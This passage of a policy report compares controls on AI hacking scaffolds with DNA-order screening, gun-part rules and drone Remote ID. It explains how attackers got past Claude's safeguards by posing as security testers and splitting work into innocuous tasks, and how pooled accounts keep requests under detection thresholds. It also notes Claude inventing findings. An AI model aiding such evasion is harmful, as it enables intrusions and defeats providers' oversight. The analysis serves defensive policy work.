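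Charging for a paid edition does not in itself make its author a criminal, but sales create records of customers, payments and support requests that may reveal what the seller knew. Helping a customer who asks how to get into a named bank's systems would be strong evidence against the seller in any of the three countries. Checking customers, refusing suspicious ones and keeping records of those decisions would help an honest seller. This is one reason ThreatBook's restriction of CyberStrikeAI to verified companies makes legal as well as commercial sense.

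Nobody is publicly known to have been arrested, charged or sued for creating or distributing ARTEX. Greig mentions no charge against the developer. Cox interviewed several people who were distributing copies, so at least some of them can be reached.

If the developer is in China, as reports suggest, Chinese law matters most. Article 285 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime, in serious cases, to supply programs made specifically for intrusion, or to supply any program to someone the supplier knows is committing an intrusion. Deciding whether ARTEX was made "specifically" for intrusion would raise the same dual-use problem as in Germany. American prosecutors could also bring charges, but China does not extradite its citizens, so they might have to wait until the developer travels abroad.

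### The effect on defenders

Security researchers have objected to these laws from the start, because a professional who misjudges an uncertain rule could go to prison. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that the British government issued guidance after researchers warned that section 3A could cover valuable tools. The CyberUp Campaign, which seeks reform of the Computer Misuse Act, argued in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that only a change in the law could reassure researchers. Prosecutors can revise their guidance, and a court does not have to follow it.

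Some evidence suggests that legal uncertainty changes behaviour. In 2007 the German developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it because of section 202c, two years before the constitutional court gave its reassuring interpretation. But examples like this do not show how many other researchers stopped, or whether defenders lost much when other people continued similar projects.

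The danger is greater in countries where officials already use vague laws against critics. In *ARTEX Didn’t Invent New Attacks. It Ended Our Grace Period*, written for the Lebanese digital rights organisation SMEX, Ladkani (2026) expects ARTEX to prompt calls for broader cybercrime laws. Authorities in South-West Asia and North Africa have often used such laws to detain journalists and human rights defenders. Ladkani argues that a ban would stop responsible researchers but not attackers who already have copies, and wants legal protection for research done in good faith.

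Such protection usually covers people who look for flaws and report them. In 2022, for example, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Scaffold authors need a different kind of protection, because their legal risk comes from what strangers do with their code. A legislature could protect authors who publish for authorised testing, do not knowingly help attackers, and respond promptly to credible reports of abuse. The law would need to define a credible report and the response it requires. Otherwise a small developer might remove a useful tool after any complaint, while a larger company could afford a lawyer and keep its version online.

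## Control of inputs, from DNA orders to model access

Even when anyone can copy the instructions for something dangerous, a government may still be able to control other things needed to carry them out. Anyone can download a virus's genome as a text file, but most biologists buy the DNA itself from a company. A hacking scaffold is free to copy, but it needs a model, and few organisations can train a strong one. Refusing an order can prevent an attack rather than punish it afterwards.

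Controlling an input works best when hobbyists cannot make it, few companies sell it, and buyers have no good substitute. Sellers also need a way to tell dangerous orders from ordinary ones, because nearly all customers are honest. Synthetic DNA still comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, as gun parts did until people could print the most important one at home.

### How a company checks a DNA order

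In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a piece of the smallpox genome, using an invented company name and the address of a house in London. The piece was 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters, and scientists had advised him on making it as harmless as possible. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) think DNA companies probably took the story as a warning about publicity as well as safety. Seven of them formed a group that summer to agree on common checks.

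A full check now has four steps:

1. Identify the customer. A new customer gives a name, institution, address and email. The company looks for the name on government watchlists and checks that the other details fit together.
2. Compare the sequence. Software looks for matches between the order and databases of known pathogens and toxins. Different DNA can produce the same protein, so the software also translates the order into protein in all six possible ways and compares the results.
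3. Investigate a match. An expert reviews any sequence of concern, which is a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The company asks who will use the DNA and why, and may want to see publications, permits or a biosafety officer's signature.
4. Decide. The company fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities, and keeps a record.

Most customers never reach the third step, which is the hardest to do well. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, report that customers often describe their plans only as "research purposes". In some sub-Saharan African countries, staff at well-known universities commonly write from private email accounts, and some respected laboratories have no formal approval process. A dishonest customer may have better paperwork, because a malicious person can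 work inside a legitimate institution (*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*).

The third step also costs money. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking a customer's legitimacy and describes cost as a major barrier to wider screening. The price of DNA has fallen steadily while experts' salaries have not, so checking takes up a growing share of what a company earns.

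AI design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer closely matches the original. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening programs on rewritten sequences cut into short fragments. Developers had recently updated all four to handle AI-designed sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for methods that rely less on comparing sequences.

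### Who has to check DNA orders

American companies have mostly screened DNA orders voluntarily. The government issued guidance in 2010, and a 2015 study found that companies widely followed it. A stronger framework was due to take effect in April 2025, but in May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

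The new policy works through buyers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must do four things:

- put every order of 50 or more letters through a screening service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
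- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test screening services and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. This improves on the 2024 framework, which relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years over a violation, which can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

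A screening requirement tied to federal funding does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The threat of losing a federal grant also would not deter an attacker working alone, who would not have one. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers can save money by screening nobody.

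Only Congress can close that gap. A Senate bill would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026), and the House has a similar bill. In June, the trade magazine GEN reported on an open letter supporting mandatory screening, whose backers included the heads of major AI laboratories and AI sceptics.

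Rules elsewhere are no stricter yet:

| Place | Main rules | Who has to follow them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is advice to suppliers and users |
| European Union | Export controls, with a Biotech Act proposed in December 2025 | Exporters now, and suppliers generally if the Act passes |

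The proposed EU law would go further than the American policy by requiring suppliers to screen orders even when the buyer has no public funding. For now, most countries rely on export controls. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that these penalise a company only if regulators find that it has shipped dangerous DNA abroad without a licence, so a careless domestic sale may not break any rule.

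American rules could still affect foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects companies abroad may adopt screening to keep selling to American laboratories. This incentive depends on the United States being a large customer, which it is for DNA.

### Split orders and benchtop machines

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but warned that an attacker could buy many short fragments from different suppliers and join them into a long dangerous sequence, according to the Chinese science news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Suppliers have to screen only fragments of 50 letters or more, and each supplier sees only its own part of the order.

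Joining short pieces of DNA used to be a serious obstacle. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new methods for assembling genomes from short pieces mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough. They work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that has made DNA screening one of its main causes, so they had a strong incentive to play the problem down. They also warn that giving screening a lower priority might one day make sense.

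The biologist George Church proposed a partial solution in 2004: a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies. The new policy is a small step towards this, because verified screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. But nobody will report a fragment that looks harmless on its own, so a careful buyer could still avoid detection by ordering the fragments from different companies.

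Benchtop synthesizers let users make DNA in their own laboratories without ordering from a supplier. The new policy requires each new machine to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It does not cover machines already in laboratories, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy those back or offer trade-ins. This gap worries Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

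Screening is still useful. It takes skill to buy fragments from several suppliers, assemble them correctly and grow a virus from them, and a person with that skill may have easier ways to get a pathogen. Screening mainly stops people who need a company to do the difficult part for them. As assembly gets easier, fewer people will need that help.

### Gun parts and printers

US federal law treats a gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism, as a firearm in its own right. Its manufacturer must give it a serial number, and a licensed dealer must record its sale and check the buyer's background. Federal law generally lets people buy barrels, triggers and other parts without these requirements.

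Some companies avoided the rules by selling kits with an unfinished frame, which the buyer completed with a drill. In 2022 ATF, the agency that regulates firearms, extended the rules to kits and partly finished frames that people can readily turn into working guns or frames. Manufacturers and gun owners sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025.

Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion describes a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a person who had never seen it before turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. He noted that police sent the government about 1,600 guns without serial numbers for tracing in 2017, and more than 19,000 in 2021. The ruling was narrow because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, so the court needed to find only that the law covered some kits and some unfinished frames. It left for later harder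 cases, such as frames that take many hours to finish.

The ruling helps with kits because a kit has a seller. It does little about a frame that someone prints at home from a downloaded file, since federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use without a licence. Legislators have therefore tried to regulate printers. A New York bill introduced in 2023 would have required a background check on anyone buying a printer capable of making a gun. More recent proposals put the check inside the printer, as the DNA policy does with benchtop synthesizers. A California bill introduced in February 2026, AB 2047, would require printers sold in the state to detect and block gun designs. New York's new law may require this too.

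Printers are much harder to control this way than DNA machines. Random changes to a DNA sequence usually spoil its function, but a designer can change the outside of a gun part, or split it in two, and still have a working part. The software might also block harmless objects of a similar shape. Many hobbyists build their own printers from ordinary motors and electronics and run them on open-source software, so they could leave out the check.

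Restricting a part also encourages people to design around it. Many European countries control barrels and other parts that withstand the pressure of firing. The FGC-9, a design released in 2020, needs no factory-made gun parts. It still needs ammunition, which is hard to make at home and which many of those countries also restrict.

### What a model provider can check

For a scaffold, the equivalent input is access to a model. The provider can monitor how the model is used, because an agent has to send the provider a request at every step. A DNA company or a gun dealer checks the customer but can't see what happens to the goods after the sale.

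Model providers first control access through accounts, which usually require an email address and a payment card or phone number. These are easy to get under a false name. Some providers ask for more. Since 2025, OpenAI has required certain API customers to show government ID before using its most advanced models.

The customer also accepts terms of use, which typically forbid breaking into a computer without the owner's permission. A provider can rarely tell whether the customer has permission, because it has no copy of the contract between a penetration tester and the client. The terms still let the provider close an account without proving that the customer committed a crime.

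Providers detect misuse partly with classifiers, programs that sort requests into harmless and suspicious ones. Investigators then examine the worst cases. A provider can refuse a request, or limit or suspend an account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how Google disables malicious accounts and uses what it learns from them to improve its classifiers and models.

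Classifiers strict enough to stop attackers will also block honest testers, who make many of the same requests. Some providers therefore offer verified access, which gives security professionals fewer refusals once they prove who they are. OpenAI started one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It resembles the tiered checks that Carter and colleagues describe for DNA orders, with light checks for everyone and closer ones for customers who want something dangerous.

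Verification would be most useful against a very common lie, the claim to be doing legitimate security work. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who told Gemini, Google's model, to act as a network security expert and claimed to be auditing a router's software for flaws. A DNA company can check a similar claim by telephoning the customer's biosafety officer, while a model on its own can't check it.

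### The espionage campaign run through Claude

The best-documented case of a provider detecting a scaffold in use is the spying campaign that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the operators had presumably already bypassed its location restrictions.

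The attackers had built their own scaffold around Claude Code. To get past Claude's safeguards, they claimed to work for legitimate security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They also had the scaffold divide each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and pass these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no copy had access to the whole attack. This is like splitting a DNA order among suppliers, except that all the pieces went to one supplier.

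That gave Anthropic a chance to put them together. The operators' deception worked long enough to start the campaign, but Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its busiest, the scaffold made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human could have typed. But speed alone would be a poor warning sign, because agents doing legitimate work are also fast. A slower campaign with fewer targets might have lasted longer.

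During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. The notifications may have mattered as much as the bans. Anthropic found signs that, after the first break-ins, the operators had passed their access to victims' networks to other teams, who could have stayed in those networks without using Claude again.

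A ban also left the operators with their scaffold, which they could presumably connect to another model. Switching would have taken some time and perhaps reduced the quality of the work. Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators already had to check its output.

The case shows that a provider can recognise an attack from a pattern of requests even when each request looks innocent, but not how often this happens. Anthropic did not publish when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed, and nobody can count the campaigns that Anthropic missed. The company has since found more campaigns. The threat index Malpedia lists labels for 37 groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, compared with one for the espionage report. That increase could come from more attackers, better detection or a broader report.

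### Subscription limits on outside scaffolds

Providers can also restrict whole classes of scaffold, as Anthropic began to do for commercial reasons in April 2026. Until then, subscribers could run OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude plan. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that one copy of OpenClaw running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices, while the most expensive subscription cost $200 a month. Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw and announced that it would extend the restriction to other outside scaffolds.

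Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for extra use or bought access through the API. Some reported that their costs would rise by 10 to 50 times. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, attributed the cutoff to capacity and said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*, 2026).

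Anthropic partly reversed the decision in May. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that subscribers could again use outside scaffolds on their paid plans, but only up to the value of a separate monthly credit. Many complained about the new limit too.

Google apparently went further and suspended accounts. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a paying user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, says subscribers lost access without warning after connecting Antigravity to OpenClaw. Another user reported a ban for using OpenCode, a different scaffold, and guessed that Google was enforcing its terms of service, but the first user had found nothing in the terms that clearly banned such tools. These are customers' reports, and they do not establish how many people Google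 suspended.

Anthropic's limits and Google's suspensions both show that a provider can tell when many customers are using a particular scaffold, and change what those customers pay or end their access within days. No code host or author could have had the same effect on copies of OpenClaw already running on people's computers. However, Anthropic did not present its limits as a safety measure, and nothing in the users' accounts suggests that Google's suspensions were one.

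A provider would find attackers harder to stop than most OpenClaw users, who had no reason to hide what they were running. An attacker could alter a scaffold so that its requests looked like those of the provider's own product. Higher prices might discourage someone who needs hundreds of attempts for one success, unless someone else is paying, but they might also push honest users towards models with less monitoring. The Antigravity user notes that the Chinese companies behind Kimi and MiniMax were already advertising that their models worked with OpenClaw.

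### Pooled accounts and stolen keys

Attackers who want to avoid a model provider's checks can use someone else's account or many accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one group of attackers trying out a free program from GitHub that opens premium accounts automatically. The program is supposed to get past the puzzles and text messages meant to stop automated sign-ups, then cancel the subscription immediately. If Google bans one of these accounts, the attackers can open another.

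A second group used software that divides work among accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Besides saving money, this hides the pattern that exposed the espionage campaign. Suppose a provider investigates any account that makes 200 suspicious requests, and an attack needs 6,000. If the attacker spreads them evenly over 40 accounts, each makes 150 and none reaches the limit. If the accounts are spread across three providers, no single company could find the pattern even by comparing all its own records.

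Providers can look for other connections, such as shared payment details or the internet addresses of known pooling services. Google uses such network data to disrupt these services. Providers could also share warnings, much as Church's clearinghouse would have done for DNA. That would work better against pooling than anything one company can do, but it would require giving competitors information about customers.

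Resellers cause a similar problem, because the person who opened the account may have passed every check and then sold access to strangers. The provider can close the account once it notices, but it won't know who the strangers were. DNA rules are meant to address this by requiring suppliers to ask whether a customer will use the order or pass it on, and requiring resellers to check the final user. A model provider could require the same check in its contracts with companies that resell access, though illegal resellers would ignore it.

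Stolen keys are even harder to control, because the account belongs to an honest customer. In March 2026 criminals planted password- and key-stealing code in LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to several models. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose many companies' model keys. It also found that the operators of PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that uses Gemini to operate victims' phones, could replace its Gemini key remotely if Google blocked the old one. Suspending a stolen key quickly may stop an attack, but it may also shut down the real owner's business, so a provider has reason to confirm the theft first. Spending limits and keys that expire after a few hours would reduce the damage even before anyone detects the theft.

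### Open-weight models and Kimi K3.1 Pro

None of these controls applies to a model that attackers run themselves. The Dutch test of ARTEX, for example, used an open-weight model without its safety restrictions. For such models, the only remaining control is over what the weights contain when the developer releases them.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later, the model ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index of general ability, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*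 (2026).

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor, probably because much of hacking consists of ordinary skills, such as reading code, running commands and working out why something failed. A company that removed those skills would no longer have a good programming model.

Removing knowledge from a model should last longer than training it to refuse. A little further training can often undo refusals because the ability is still there, while missing knowledge has to be put back. But material on cyberattacks is easy to find, and people can fine-tune the model on it. A scaffold can also supply some of it while the agent works. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers trying an add-on for Claude Code that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real software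 flaws. Other scaffolds have raised scores on programming tests by more than the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed, although nobody has published such a comparison for this model and this test.

Moonshot's approach may still be worth copying because it has little effect on other users, applies to every copy of the weights, and is one of the few measures an open-weight developer can take. How well it works will depend on what competitors do, since an attacker can choose whichever open model has lost the least capability.

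### Privacy, competition and independent research

Monitoring model use requires people or software to read what customers send. An agent's requests can include private messages, source code and company documents, and a provider may have to keep them for weeks to connect separate parts of an attack. DNA companies can reduce this problem with SecureDNA, a free screening system that compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, so customers don't have to reveal their designs. Model providers can't easily do the same, because they are looking for a purpose spread across many requests and have no fixed list of text to compare those requests with.

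Governments will also want these records. The law firm Paul, Weiss concluded from the espionage case that American AI companies should expect their government and its allies to use them for surveillance of foreign threats. Reporting a confirmed attack is easy to defend, but giving officials continuous access to ordinary customers' conversations would be far more intrusive and would give people doing sensitive but lawful work a good reason to switch to an open-weight model.

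Access controls can also help a provider against its competitors. Anthropic's subscriptions continued to cover Claude Code when they stopped covering OpenClaw. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. The cost figures make Anthropic's explanation plausible, and Cherny contributed code to make OpenClaw cheaper to run. But a company could make the same decision for worse reasons and call it a safety measure. One protection would be to require providers to apply any safety restriction on outside scaffolds to their own scaffolds too, unless they can show that the risks differ.

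DNA screening also raises concern about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. Hopkins lists this among the main risks. Major American suppliers support a law covering the whole market, which would stop less careful companies from undercutting them. Large suppliers could afford strict checks more easily than new ones, so they might support stricter checks than safety requires.

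Many independent researchers have no employer, client or company email address to show, so they would have trouble getting verified access, just as they would with joining a register of approved testers. If only companies qualify, these researchers will get more refusals than the professionals they compete with, or will use open-weight models that nobody monitors.

They may also have no way to challenge a mistake. When the US government wrote its 2010 guidance on DNA, it rejected a suggestion to let customers appeal refused orders, because companies already reserved the right to refuse anyone. The suspended Antigravity users describe slow, automated rejections of their appeals. A provider that restricts security work could at least have a person review each appeal by a fixed date.

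Carter and colleagues describe a more flexible way to check people who don't belong to a well-known institution. Under their forms for DNA suppliers, an unfamiliar organisation can qualify with any two of several kinds of evidence, such as legal registration, safety training or official certification. A model provider checking security researchers could similarly accept a record of flaws reported to vendors, a client's written permission or a reference from an established researcher instead of a company affiliation.

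## Rules for operating agents and protection of targets

A model provider's checks do not affect someone who runs an open-weight model at home. A government can let that person build an agent and still regulate what the agent may do and who is responsible for it. Such rules do not burden people who only write or study scaffolds. But they work only if users comply or investigators can find those who don't. Otherwise, the target has to rely on its own defences.

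### Hobby drones and open autopilots

A hobby drone stays level because its autopilot, a small computer, reads its sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. ArduPilot, one of the best-known open-source autopilot programs, grew out of an online hobbyist community in the late 2000s. Anyone can change it and load it onto cheap hardware. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets people build drones with such software and regulates how they fly them.

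The FAA at first had little power over hobbyists. In 2012, Congress barred the agency from making rules about model aircraft that met five conditions, according to the appeals court opinion in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018). The owner had to fly only for fun, follow a national hobbyist organisation's safety guidelines, keep the aircraft to 55 pounds or less, give way to crewed aircraft and notify any airport within five miles.

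In December 2015 the FAA nonetheless required owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. John Taylor, who flew model aircraft, sued, and in 2017 the court held that the rule violated the 2012 law. Courthouse News reported that the judges noted Congress was "always free to repeal or amend" its ban. Congress restored registration that year, and in 2018 it repealed the hobbyists' exemption.

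Taylor had won on the wording of a statute, so Congress could reverse the result within months. If an author used the First Amendment to defeat a ban on publishing code, Congress could not reverse that result by statute. Rules on operation are therefore easier to restore after a defeat in court than bans on publication.

Registration is a small burden for drone owners, who give a name and contact details, mark a number on the drone and pay $5 every three years. More than two million had registered by January 2021, according to the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The agency counts each registration as an act of compliance, but this count omits everyone who never registered. The FAA usually just explains the rules to unregistered flyers and reserves fines for serious cases, such as flying near large crowds or interfering with crewed aircraft.

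### Remote ID and who complies with it

The FAA added Remote ID because nobody can read a number on a drone in flight. The FAA calls it a "digital license plate", according to *Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast its identifier, its position and the position of its pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the authorities can look up the owner. Many newer drones have Remote ID built in. The owner of an older or home-built drone generally has to attach a broadcasting module or fly at an approved site.

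Many owners do neither. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) describes research for the FAA that used sensors to record more than 6,000 flights. Barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. The sensors cannot detect a drone that isn't broadcasting, so the researchers presumably worked out these shares from other records, which makes the figures less certain than a direct count. The sensors were also reliable only within about a mile.

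Jonathan Rupprecht, an aviation lawyer, found far worse compliance in one part of the FAA's registry. In December 2025, according to Rupprecht Law, he checked 7,459 drones from the four makers he dealt with most. For 4,630 of them, the registered serial number did not match a drone with built-in Remote ID. Those owners should have registered a module instead, and only 18 had. Some of the rest may have fitted a module but registered the wrong number, so the count does not show how many drones fail to broadcast Remote ID. Rupprecht thinks many operators assume the manufacturer has taken care of everything. He wants the FAA to check for built-in Remote ID before it approves a model, so that customers don't have to.

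Police also need a way to use the signal. The state, local and tribal forces that GAO contacted in 2024 knew little about Remote ID. By January 2026, the FAA had a system for looking up registrations, and that March it demonstrated an application to local police. GAO still lists a separate Department of Homeland Security application as unfinished.

None of this restrains someone who wants to fly unseen. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bombers at several air bases, and some of those drones ran ArduPilot. American flight rules do not apply in that war, and no army would broadcast its pilots' positions to the enemy. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, but a smuggler can download the same software and leave off the Remote ID module just as easily. Remote ID mostly helps with careless or ignorant pilots. An airport or prison that fears a deliberate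 intruder needs equipment to detect drones that aren't broadcasting.

### OpenClaw's rise in China

China tried several rules on the use of agents in 2026, after OpenClaw became very popular there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026) cites a security company's count of 85,000 active copies in China in mid-March, compared with 48,900 in the United States. Hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters to have the technology company's engineers install OpenClaw. One Beijing programmer who began installing it as a side job had 7,000 orders and more than 100 employees within weeks.

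Officials encouraged much of this. One district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw applications, and another used OpenClaw to build an agent for civil servants. Meanwhile, some users complained that their agents had deleted documents or failed to follow instructions.

In early March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports that some employees could not install it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only needed approval first. Several had to report any copy they had already installed for a security check. A person at one government agency told Reuters that managers there had advised staff against OpenClaw but had not banned it. Both reports rely on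 unnamed sources, and Reuters could not establish how widely the restrictions applied.

According to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, the industry ministry's vulnerability database advised everyone else to run the latest official version, give the agent as few permissions as possible and limit its exposure to the internet. It also told users not to use administrator accounts, turn off the activity log or install skills that request passwords. This advice was sensible, given the malicious skills already in circulation, but demanding for people who had queued to have someone else install the program.

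### What the May document requires

On 8 May three Chinese authorities, including the internet regulator, issued a broader document on agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The document divides decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to use measures such as official filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the document relies mainly on companies to assess themselves and on platforms to enforce their own rules.

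China's document on AI agents reads mostly like a plan, with many instructions to "explore" or "study" something, and its security chapter sets no fines or deadlines. The state news agency Xinhua calls it guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The lawyer Wang Xinrui, quoted in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026), describes it as a supporting document for the government's existing plan to spread AI, and expects legislation to follow.

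| Measure | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of early March | Staff of state bodies, state-owned companies and banks | Some were bans, some required approval and some gave advice |
| Security guidance of March | Anyone running OpenClaw | Advice |
| Document of 8 May | Officials, industry bodies and companies | Policy that needs further rules or standards to carry it out |

The strictest measures therefore applied to state employees, while everyone else received advice. At the same time, the government was trying to increase the use of agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks of agents. It also repeats a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027.

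Even a binding version would be easier to enforce against some copies than others. Tencent could recall an agent that it runs for customers, because it controls the service. Nobody could recall a copy of OpenClaw that someone had downloaded from GitHub and changed, though a regulator could order a bank to stop using such a copy.

### Employers' bans and the project's answer

Private employers can impose similar bans because they own the office computers and can dismiss people. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, said that people might be fired for using it at some American companies and for not using it at many Chinese ones. This was his impression, not a survey finding. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, an announcement on the project's website, that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default. Lin gives no figures, and the claim helps promote the new product,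 though it is free.

OpenClaw Enterprise is meant to change those departments' minds. It lets an organisation run many agents from one place on its own servers, with detailed permissions, barriers between trusted and untrusted work, and auditable records. OpenAI started the project and gave it to the independent OpenClaw Foundation. OpenAI and the software company Red Hat were testing it internally in September 2026, before its first full release.

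A ban is simple to explain and needs no new software, but some employees will run the agent on a personal laptop, where the company has no record of it. A managed version gives them less reason to do so, but someone has to set the permissions and read the records. A small company without an IT department may find a ban more realistic. Either approach can prevent an employee's agent from deleting files or leaking customers' data, but has no effect on outsiders who want to attack the company.

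### Could agents carry something like Remote ID?

An identifier for agents would let a website, or later an investigator, connect an agent's actions to the person running it. China's May document proposes registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and hold information about their developers and certificates. The UK's NCSC also recommends distinct identities for agents, together with limited permissions and monitoring, according to Darktrace's *AI agents*, a security company's summary. That advice is for organisations managing their own agents, which is easier than identifying a stranger's. A system for the open internet could work like this:

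1. Registration. The operator gives a registry a name and contact details. The registry issues an identifier and links it to a secret cryptographic key that the operator holds.
2. Signing. The scaffold adds the identifier to each request it sends to an outside service, with a signature that only someone holding the key can produce.
3. Checking. The service verifies the signature and asks the registry whether the identifier is still valid. It can then accept the request, limit what the agent may do or turn it away.
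4. Logging. The scaffold records the user's goal, the model's outputs, each tool action and any approval. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a later change to one entry no longer matches the rest.
5. Tracing. After an incident, the target gives the identifier to investigators, who obtain the operator's name from the registry and ask for the log.

An operator could still recalculate every code after changing an entry. To prevent this, the scaffold could regularly send the latest code to an outside company, which would not need to see the log.

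The log could matter as much as the identifier. If an agent broke into a server, investigators could use the log to see what the user had asked for and approved, which could clear an honest user or expose a false story. The log would also contain private messages and business documents, so investigators should need legal authority to read it. Publishing the operator's name with every request would be even worse for privacy, because any website could then track what people's agents do.

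Signing and logging happen inside the scaffold, so developers can leave them out and users can delete them. The Chinese guidance tells users not to turn off their logs because the software lets them do so. A criminal could also steal an honest user's key, as already happens with keys for models. A model provider could keep its own record of model calls, which the scaffold's user could not erase, but that would not help with an open-weight model run on a private computer.

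A missing identifier is also harder to notice online than in the air. A guard who sees a drone and receives no signal knows that something may be wrong. But most visits to a website come from people, who would carry no agent identifier. Suppose agents make 1,000 of a site's 10,000 daily visits and identify themselves in half of them. Of the 9,500 visits without an identifier, only 500, about 5%, come from agents. Blocking all 9,500 would shut out 9,000 human visits.

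Identifiers are more promising where a service can require them. A bank could refuse automated payments from unregistered agents and leave its ordinary website open to people. This would help with disputed purchases and faulty agents, but it would not stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in the bank's software and so bypasses the payment service's checks. If governments want identifiers, experience with the drone registry suggests building them into popular scaffolds and switching them on by default, since few people will add one themselves.

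### Patching, sign-ins and exposed services

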